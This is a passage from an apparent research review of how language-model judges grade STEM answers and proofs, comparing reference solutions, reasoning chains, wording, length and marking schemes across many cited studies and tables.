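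When given the whole solution, the judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the unaltered ones. Much of their apparent success therefore came from a general tendency to report errors. A judge with this tendency would produce many false negatives under L2L.

Evidence is mixed on which types of error language models detect best. In the single-step test, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, such as a plus turned into a minus. It caught 81% of moderately reworded steps, though there were only 37 of these. It also did better when the altered step contained more mathematical symbols. But *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, found that language models tended to be worst at detecting computational errors.

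Some errors had little effect on marks even when they changed the main conclusion. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in a data-science submission that the graders had given 95%. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially, even though another of the errors was a headline that misstated the main finding. A grader that relied on an overall impression would behave this way, but the test used a single submission and percentage marks instead of a right-or-wrong verdict.

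None of these mathematics experiments gave the judge a reference solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested models with and without one in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, but they used naturally occurring errors and asked the models to locate the first wrong step in solutions already known to be wrong. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39% to 44% on competition problems and from 54% to 64% on school problems. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to pick a step much later than the actual mistake.

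A more direct test of the partial-correctness illusion would be to plant the same mistake in solutions of different lengths, carry it through to the result, and give the judge the reference solution. If correct steps make a judge more lenient, it should accept more of the longer solutions. Length alone could also affect the verdict, so the test would also need solutions lengthened with steps irrelevant to the problem.

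## Experiments that change the reference the judge sees

An L2L judge may pass a wrong solution because the reference misled it or because it used the reference too little. Researchers can begin to tell these two causes apart by changing the reference while keeping the responses fixed.

### Taking the reference away

The oldest test of this kind is the small 2023 one by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. GPT-4 first solved each problem independently, then used its own solution as the reference when judging. Adding this reference cut the number of wrong answers it passed from 14 to 3 in 20 trials.

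This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the GPT-4 references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the benchmark from the 2023 study, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 new questions in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote a full worked answer to each new question, so the judge's task was close to L2L. Six models produced 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response and were told to fail any with a wrong part. The researchers excluded the 14% without a clear consensus from the analysis.

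The study measures agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of verdicts on which judge and experts agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a response. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows κ for three of the five judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

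| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(κ also depends on the share of right responses in each group, so it is safer to read along a row than to compare rows.)

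Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. A correct reference made up most of the difference. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as human references when other judges used them too, with an average κ of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the human references.

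LLM judges tend to give incorrect answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in tests across three languages. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally brought the judges closer to human annotators. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports the same problem when judges mark exams without the rubric, and attributes nearly all of the rubric's value to the official answer it contains.

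Even a much stronger judge accepts far more wrong answers when it can't see the reference. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, computed reference answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from a database of 45,441 device records. They then had judges mark 4,530 short answers, about four fifths of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers without the reference and 0.1% with it. Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% without it and 17.0% with it.

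The 11.1% is an average over six question-answering systems. The most accurate of them queried the database directly, and its mistakes were subtle, such as taking a mean where the question asked for a median. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers without the key and 0.8% with it. When Opus saw the queries and their results instead of the key, it accepted 26.0%.

The answer key in this experiment was a computed value with a tolerance, and the answers were two to five sentences long. Han and colleagues therefore show that a strong judge can make almost no false positives when it compares a short answer with a short reference. Their results are much weaker evidence about how well a judge compares two long derivations.

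### Five judges on school and university physics

The closest test in physics is a Durham University study by Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five judges marked the same 1,151 answers with no solution, with the correct solution and, as discussed earlier, with a false one. The questions came from university textbooks and from English school exams taken at about 16 and 18, and GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers. Three human markers supplied the comparison marks, usually by majority vote.

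The table gives the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. The committee's mark is the mean of the five judges' marks.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
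| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 0.051 on average. Each marker's vote counts towards that majority, so this figure understates how much the markers disagreed with each other.

The correct solution helped every judge, almost entirely on flawed answers. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. Its overall error fell from 0.127 to 0.083, which implies that its error on the remaining 499 answers fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

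Adding the solution to the prompt also made the judges less likely to all be wrong together. Without it, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero. With it, they did so for only 2. One of the 13 was for a question that asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer left out the pressure of the air above the water and got 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million.

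With a reference solution, the number of correct answers that all five judges rejected rose from 9 to 12. Even without one, the judges had rejected some answers for trivial differences. One response said that a 100-metre football pitch is 9.361 yards longer than a 100-yard one, and all five judges gave it zero, although the textbook's answer of 9.4 is the same number rounded. A reference doesn't make a judge more tolerant of rounding, and Yeadon and colleagues suggest it can make the judge stricter by giving it a narrower template.

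Along with the solution, the judges received a new system message telling them to be strict about what earns credit, and this alone could reduce over-crediting and increase under-crediting. The rise in under-crediting from 9 to 12 is also small enough to be chance, but the fall in over-crediting from 13 to 2 is harder to dismiss.

### The cork problem

One of the two remaining over-credited answers was to a question about comparing a hot water bottle and a heated seed pack fairly, where the judges accepted vaguer wording than the human markers did. The other answer at first looks like the kind of false positive that worries users of L2L.

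In one physics problem, a host pours leftover wine into a jug and inserts a cork 2 cm across, in direct contact with the wine. The official answer is a force of 5.76 × 10³ N. The response got about 5,882 N, and all five judges, who could see the official answer, gave it the mark. Yeadon and colleagues attribute this to lenient marking of flawed physics, because the response calculated the extra force on the base of the jug instead of the force on the cork.

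However, the judges may have been right. The numbers fit a familiar textbook problem in which the host hits the cork with a force of 120 N and the base of the jug, 14 cm across, breaks off. The base is seven times as wide as the cork, so it has 49 times the area. The wine transmits the pressure equally, so the extra force on the base is 49 × 120 = 5,880 N, almost exactly what the response gave. The official answer is 120 N less, which is what subtracting the force on the cork would give. If this is the source of the question, the response was correct and the reference was wrong. The human markers worked from the question and the reference answer, so they would have had little reason to notice.

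In the cork case, even if the response was wrong, its result differed from the official one by only 2%, and a judge might have attributed the difference to rounding. In the puck problem, the wrong result is twice the right one. The cork case is therefore weak evidence that five judges would overlook an obvious mismatch in a final value.

Most of the school and textbook questions are also much shorter than the puck problem. They carry one or two marks, and their solutions may be a single number or sentence. Texts this short contain few correct steps that could sway a judge, and the judge is unlikely to confuse one text with the other. The judges' errors grew with the number of marks available, but this explained only about a fifth of the variation. The study's 771 university exam questions, which mostly carry three to six marks, would have made a better test, but Durham does not release their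 solutions, so the judges marked those answers without them.

### Following a false reference or overruling it

For the third condition, Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt each reference solution, for example by doubling its main value, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the judge wrongly withheld roughly 4% to 12% of the marks when it saw no solution or the correct one, and 29% to 60% when it saw the corrupted one.

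The reference strongly influenced the judges' marks but did not fully determine them. Correct answers still kept between 40% and 71% of their marks on average, depending on the judge, when the reference contradicted them. Only five fully correct answers got zero from all five judges.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite, that judges often do not grade by a reference that conflicts with their stored knowledge. It tested 13 judges on short factual questions, replacing the true reference with a false one. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a "plausible" swap was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a "random" swap was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.

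Each judge saw two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false reference. When given the false reference, the judge was supposed to pass the answer that matched it and fail the other. The table shows each judge's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | True reference | Random swap | True reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
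| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

(Each swap has its own true-reference column because the two tests used different candidate answers.)

The judges erred mostly by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%, so it must also have passed at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference in its prompt.

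When the false reference matched the judge's own answer, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. The judges could evidently compare answers with the reference but sometimes relied more on their own knowledge. A more explicit instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Part of the conflict with the Durham results comes from how each study defines an error. Lee and colleagues count following the false reference as correct, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as a mistake. A judge that always followed the reference would get a perfect score in the first study and do very badly in the second. GPT-5's near-perfect score in the first study is therefore consistent with the Durham result for GPT-5.2, a later model in the same family, which had almost the largest false-solution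 error there.

The older judges in Lee and colleagues' study account for much of the remaining difference from the Durham results. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable. This is true of size alone, but GPT-5's performance barely declined, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B declined much less than the ordinary one. All five Durham judges were of a later generation than GPT-4o.

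The questions differ too. A judge that remembers a fact can check the reference against it. To reject a false solution to a physics calculation, the judge has to redo the calculation, and the Durham judges returned only a mark, with no written working. The Durham corruptions also resemble plausible swaps, which the judges of Lee and colleagues accepted more readily than random ones. A force that is twice too large is a more plausible answer to a physics question than the name of someone who never played football is to a football question.

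Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to contain an error that changed the final answer. The judges' average agreement with the experts fell to a κ of 0.21, well below the 0.46 they had reached on the same questions without any reference. Most of the added errors were false negatives, in which judges rejected correct responses. In some cases, though, a judge identified the reference as wrong, overruled it and graded the response correctly. An unrelated reference, taken from another question, did not lower agreement, with a κ of 0.50.

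A judge that follows a false reference will also pass any wrong response that matches it. Lee and colleagues wrote such responses on purpose, and GPT-5's 95.3% accuracy on random SciQ swaps means it passed at least 90% of them. In the other two studies, a wrong response could match the false reference only by coincidence. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) used mistakes that real models had made, but in the values that models pass to software tools, not in STEM solutions. Its experiment changed only one value in the reference. On two benchmarks, all four judges' acceptance rates fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones.

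The same could happen under L2L if an instructor's solution contained a mistake that models also tend to make. If an instructor wrote 2L√(m/M) for the puck problem, a judge that follows the reference would pass the constructed wrong response and fail the right one. A judge that is good at mechanics might reject the instructor's answer. Departing from the reference helps only when the reference is wrong, so a benchmark builder who has checked the references carefully would do better with a judge that follows them.

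### One acceptable answer or one of many

Even a correct reference can make a judge worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in news summaries. Given the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Given a correct, human-written reference summary as well, it wrongly flagged 70%. It also found more of the real errors, 93% instead of 84%, but not nearly enough to make up for the false alarms.

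| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy on news summaries |
|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.565 |
| Summary and reference | 0.552 |
| Summary and article | 0.769 |
| Summary, article and reference | 0.618 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors the judge finds and the share of correct text it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5. A good summary can select different facts than the reference summary does. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article it was given confirmed them.

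Kumar and colleagues got the opposite result on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge had no supporting material, 0.852 when it had the relevant background text, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead. Adding the reference to the background text raised accuracy by about five points. They had not planned this second experiment, but two repeats gave nearly the same figures. They conclude that a reference is useful when a question has only one correct answer and harmful when many different answers would be acceptable.

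*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast judge models. With a reference, 11 of them reached 90–93% accuracy on JudgeBench, where the reference determines which answer is correct. On another benchmark, where many items have no single checkable answer, a checklist worked better than a reference for 11 of the 14. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 short answers produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, mostly because the references were incomplete.

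A worked physics solution combines the two kinds. Its last line gives the only acceptable result, L√(m/M), but the derivation above it is one of several that would be acceptable. (Proofs have no such last line and are a separate case.) An L2L judge receives the whole reference solution, while an L2S judge receives only the final result, which every correct response must match. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found far more false negatives under L2L. But L2L also produced more than twice as many false positives as L2S in their experiment, which the news-summary result doesn't predict. In the news-summary experiment, the extra reference made the judge more likely to reject correct text and, if anything, better at catching errors.

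### Reading the reference's answer into the response

Context-induced judge error requires the judge to see the reference solution, and the experiments above show that the reference strongly influences the verdict. However, a correct reference usually prevents more false positives than it causes, since judges accepted more wrong answers when they had no reference.

That comparison doesn't settle the case against L2L, because the usual alternative to a full reference solution is a short one rather than none. Knowing the right answer might help a judge, but help less when the answer comes after two pages of algebra. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give the same judge the full solution in one condition and only its final value in another. Of the experiments described so far, only the comparison by Gao and colleagues comes close, but their short list also identified the values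 to look for.

In the most specific version of the error, the judge mistakes the reference's result for the response's own. One could test for this by deleting the last line of the constructed wrong response, so that the response never states a distance, and changing the reference's result to an arbitrary expression, 3L√(m/M). If the judge then reported 3L√(m/M) as the response's answer, it would almost certainly have copied it from the reference.

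None of the studies here ran such a test, and most of their data is not enough to identify a misreading afterwards. The Durham judges returned only a mark, so there is no record of what they thought each response's result was.

Krumdick and colleagues let their judges write out their reasoning, which is the nearest thing to direct evidence. When the reference was deliberately wrong, almost no response should have matched it, yet the judges still passed some. Most of these verdicts came from reasoning errors, such as claiming that the reference and the response agreed when they did not. A judge that makes this mistake with a correct reference will pass a wrong solution. But Krumdick and colleagues do not count such cases. Many of the responses were also right, so a judge may have recognised a right answer and claimed agreement to justify passing it, without misreading either text.

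## Experiments that change the reasoning the judge sees

Researchers can test for fluency bias by keeping an answer fixed and changing the reasoning around it. If a judge rejects the incorrect answer 2L√(m/M) on its own but accepts it after a tidy derivation, the derivation caused the false positive.

Experiments of this kind often don't separate the length, fluency (smooth and confident wording), and informative detail that a derivation adds. Length might impress a judge by itself, while informative detail is something a good judge should use. Step 3 of the constructed puck response, which sets the constant to 2Lv₀, is informative because a judge without a reference could find the mistake there. Restating the problem first would add only length, and opening step 3 with "it follows at once that" would add little but fluency.

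### Adding the reasoning chain

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) sampled 500 questions each from NQ and HotpotQA (factual questions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). One model answered each question. A judge then saw the question and answer, with or without the reasoning chain the model had produced before answering. The judge had to reply "certain" if sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without showing any working. It never saw a reference, which is a major difference from L2L.

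The team tested ten judges. Based on size and how well the models answer factual questions, it classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and the other seven as weak. The paper gives wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The false-positive rates below are that share divided by the share of answers that were wrong. They cover the six judges used in all three tests. Each cell shows the rate when the judge saw the answer alone, then the rate when it also saw the reasoning chain.

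| Judge | NQ, answers by Qwen3-8B | NQ, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 | MATH500, answers by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% | 53% → 84% |
| Qwen3-14B (weak) | 50% → 81% | 30% → 93% | 34% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (weak) | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% | 74% → 70% |
| GPT-4o (strong) | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% | 1% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (strong) | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% | 83% → 87% |
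| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% | 70% → 54% |

On NQ questions answered by the small model Qwen3-8B, all seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the model's reasoning. A chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. In one example, the model placed the Green Day song "21 Guns" on the wrong album, then gave a consistent but false account of the girl in its video.

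When shown the reasoning, the strong judges accepted fewer wrong answers on this set, or about as many, but some of the drop came from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. Claude rejected 44% of the right answers with the reasoning, up from 9% without it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because over three quarters of the answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, fell from 81% to 74%. The reasoning chains were raw thinking, full of remarks such as "I need to make sure", and Claude may have treated hesitation as a sign of error.

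When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning misled every judge. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%. This is the study's best evidence for fluency bias, and Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looked plausible and well structured. But they didn't measure fluency, and specific false claims in the reasoning may have persuaded the judges instead. A judge can check a line of algebra, but it can't check a claim about who appeared in a music video if it doesn't already know.

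The mathematics results are less uniform. The MATH500 column comes from a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers. Seeing the reasoning made both Qwen judges much more lenient, but the strong judges differed widely. When they wrote no working of their own, GPT-4o accepted only 1 of the 70 wrong answers, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 49. Differences in mathematical ability don't explain that gap, so the figures for individual judges need caution. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B gave only 30 wrong answers. As a judge, it accepted 12 of them without the reasoning and 26 with it, while Claude accepted 9 without it and 11 with it.

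### Disturbing the chain

To isolate fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the NQ reasoning chains, including one that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. They then made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of all answers, right and wrong together, that three judges accepted when the statements came at the start.

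| Judge | Original chain | Four true statements | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The effect was usually smaller when the statements came at the end. GPT-4o, for instance, then accepted 39.2% of answers with the true statements.

Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency influences judges. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that judges mark down reasoning that contains irrelevant material, because the inserted sentences are themselves fluent and the wording of the original chain didn't change. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of answers when 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected nearly all the right ones too. It seems to have rejected answers for any oddity, which isn't the same as accepting wrong answers because they are well written.

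The change to factual accuracy has a similar limitation, because the false statements were unrelated to the question. The experiment does give some evidence about length, since most judges accepted fewer answers even though the insertions made every chain longer.

### Students and models with a justification

In mathematics, people who can already check an answer seem to gain little from seeing the reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge model answers to 40 MATH500 problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification. They had about three minutes per problem, with no reference, scratch paper or calculator. Their accuracy was 83.6% for answers alone and 80.9% with justifications. With roughly 150 judgments in each condition, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

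Three small language models judged the same answers, and their average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justifications. This gain overstates the benefit because the researchers had chosen the 40 problems so that models' quick verdicts on the answers alone would be wrong about half the time. When the models could first write up to 256 tokens of working, they scored 85.0% on answers alone and 90.8% with justifications.

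Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models' wrong answers came with more convincing justifications. They looked at wrong answers that the judges had rejected when shown the answer alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the judges still rejected 84% of these after reading justifications from OLMo2-7B, a small model, but only 28% after reading those from DeepSeek-V3. (The judges could write out working only when they saw the answer alone, which may have lowered both figures.)

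This resembles what happened with DeepSeek-V3.1's answers on NQ, and it is relevant to L2L, where the tested model is often strong. Better writing is one possible reason. Another is that a strong model fails mostly on hard questions, where its mistakes may be difficult to spot however they are worded.

### Rewording without changing the answer

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing fluency alone. They had a model reword three small models' justifications in a professional style, as numbered steps, or in simpler language, without changing the answers. On MATH500, none of the styles made the judges consistently more likely to miss errors.

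Among wrong GSM8K answers that had already fooled the judges when shown alone, the professional style cut the share they caught by 7.5 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on which model had answered. Simplifying the language cut it by 9.9 to 19.0 points. Because plainer wording lowered the share at least as much, fluency bias is an unlikely explanation for the professional style's effect. The rewriting model may instead have removed clues to the mistakes. These figures are rough, as each model gave only about 25 to 50 wrong answers.

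Adding information had a more consistent effect. In another version, the rewriting model compared the response with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out possible errors. The share of these wrong answers that judges caught then rose by 5.6 to 18.2 percentage points, on both mathematics sets and for all three models.

Two other studies suggest that style has little influence on mathematics marks. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to student work without changing its correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were told to ignore style, but still showed clear bias on essays and little in mathematics or programming. The study used only 180 responses across the three subjects, so it could have missed a small effect.

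*RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format but keeping the same logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points, so style was not the main reason for those errors. The figure doesn't separate marks that were too high from marks that were too low.

### Length and confident tone

Evidence that judges favour long or assertive responses comes mostly from outside STEM. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench from pairs of responses to general requests, in which humans had labelled the better one. A model rewrote the worse response to be longer or more assertive and the better one to be less so. For example, "0.11 is greater than 0.9" might become "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". The researchers then counted how many of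 a judge's correct preferences flipped.

| Judge | Flipped by length | Flipped by assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% |

Length mattered more than tone for all four judges, and the newer ones were much less sensitive than GPT-3.5. The flip rates also overstate the net harm. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude changed 384 correct preferences to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about two points.

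Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for STEM, and their judges had no reference. Choosing between two responses also differs from deciding whether a single response is correct. A judge could prefer the longer of two wrong solutions and still mark both wrong under L2L.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on much longer outputs, averaging about 9,250 tokens. Most are research reports, literature surveys, clinical reviews or creative writing. Only one of the benchmark's six datasets involves judging whether a final answer is correct, and its 316 responses average about 3,050 tokens.

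On that dataset, the judges averaged 55% accuracy without a reference and 82% with one. The benchmark's accuracy figures don't show how many of the remaining errors were false positives. In tests without references, four of the stronger judges generally did worse on longer responses. Length may not be the cause, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Accuracy also tended to fall with length on literature surveys and on one of the two sets of research reports. It didn't decline steadily on the other three datasets, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts.

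One case from computational chemistry shows how a judge can reward irrelevant detail. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The response was long, well organised and full of background, and we can't tell from this case which of those qualities raised the score. The response was also a research report, with no single correct result to check.

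### The cost of hiding the derivation

Withholding the reasoning can make a judge less accurate. On GSM8K answers written by DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o rejected 163 of the 478 right answers when it saw only the answer, but only 9 when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning also led it to accept 16 of the 22 wrong answers, up from 5. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 95%, although accepting every answer would have scored slightly higher.

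So the reasoning mainly helped GPT-4o recognise right answers rather than catch wrong ones. Some evidence suggests that reasoning can also help judges catch errors. On NQ, DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 76%, when it saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains. Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted fewer wrong answers about solar cells when Han and colleagues showed it the database queries behind them.

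Hiding the derivation does less harm when the judge has a correct reference, because it can compare the results directly. But as in S2S, the judge can't see how symbols are defined or tell whether the reasoning is sound.

### Fluency bias when a correct reference is present

The evidence that fluency bias affects L2L is weak. In the experiments where added reasoning swayed judges, the judges had no reference, and the solutions' content changed as well as their wording. Experiments that changed mainly the wording found little consistent effect in mathematics. A judge with a correct reference also has less need to rely on how convincing a solution sounds. Fluency may still cause some L2S false positives, but Gao and colleagues' comparison could not settle whether it does.

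A direct test would start with responses with results known to be wrong and write a polished and a plain version of each, with the same steps, result and length. For step 3 of the puck response, the polished version could read "Since the puck departs at 2v₀, the conserved product equals 2Lv₀", and the plain version "puck goes at 2v₀ after the first hit, so the constant is just 2Lv₀". Experts would check that the rewording had neither fixed nor hidden the mistake. The same judge would then grade each version both with and without the full reference solution.

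If the judge accepted more of the polished versions even with the reference, fluency bias would be contributing to L2L's false positives. If it did so only without the reference, the bias would exist but would not be a problem for L2L. Testing right responses in both wordings would show whether polish makes the judge more lenient in general, and testing a third version padded with restatements would measure the effect of length.

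The test would need more wrong responses than the roughly 122 that Gao and colleagues had. Suppose that, with the reference present, the judge accepted the polished version but not the plain one for 8% of wrong responses, and did the reverse for 2%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take a little over 200 wrong responses.

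## Expert-graded proofs, where there is no short answer to check

A proof has no final value to compare, so S2S can't replace L2L here. A false positive is a flawed proof that the judge passes. If the judge gives marks instead of verdicts, the equivalent error is a mark well above the expert's.

### Six judges and four kinds of context

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a collection built from 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American university contest. Three 2025 models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, for a total of 435. Experts marked the proofs on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. Two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks differed by at most one point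 in 87.5% of cases. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment, which may have brought some of their marks closer to the LLM judges' marks.

Six judge models then marked the proofs with no context, with the reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both the solution and the scheme. A marking scheme lists what earns or loses marks on a specific problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. The table shows how far the average judge mark was above (+) or below (−) the expert mark.

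| Judge | No context | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The "reference only" column is ordinary L2L, and every judge marked too high there. The experts' average mark was about 2.4, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra 1.29 marks raised the average by more than half, and DeepSeek-R1's extra 2.45 doubled it. The reference removed about half of o3's over-marking but hardly any of DeepSeek-R1's. The marking scheme reduced over-marking much more. With the scheme alone, every judge except GPT-4o was within half a mark of the experts on average, and o3 and GPT-5 marked slightly too low.

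With both documents, o3's marks were typically off by 0.96, but the errors nearly cancelled out, so its marks were only 0.01 too low on average.

Without context, o3 had trouble judging how much of a proof was complete. It over-marked poor proofs the most, by an average of 1.7 marks on those worth 0 to 2. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave about 0.8 marks less than it did with both documents.

### Why a marking scheme removes more generosity

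The example in Ma and colleagues' paper is a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A polynomial P of degree n has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a root that isn't real.

The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

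1. It is enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. Leaving out one root at a time gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only n − 2 positions remain, and two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same position.
3. The product of the factors those two polynomials share must then have two neighbouring zero coefficients.
4. A polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct can't have two neighbouring zeros.

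The marking scheme gives one mark for the first step and two for each of the others. It caps the total at 5 if the proof of step 4 is flawed, and at 3 if the response stops after step 2. It explicitly gives no marks for an unjustified "without loss of generality", a theorem stated but not used, specific examples, or the remark that no root of P is zero.

Suppose a response remarks that no root is zero, writes "without loss of generality, n = k + 1", works through one cubic, names Rolle's theorem (which the reference uses in step 4) and asserts the conclusion. Most of this has a counterpart in the reference. A judge with only the reference would have no guidance on what these matches are worth, so it might give 2 or 3 marks, while the scheme gives 0.

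The reference is an example of a proof that earns a 7, but most of the proofs in ProofBench fell far short of that. Even the strongest of the three models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. For the rest, the judge has to decide how many points an incomplete or broken argument should get, and the scheme specifies this directly.

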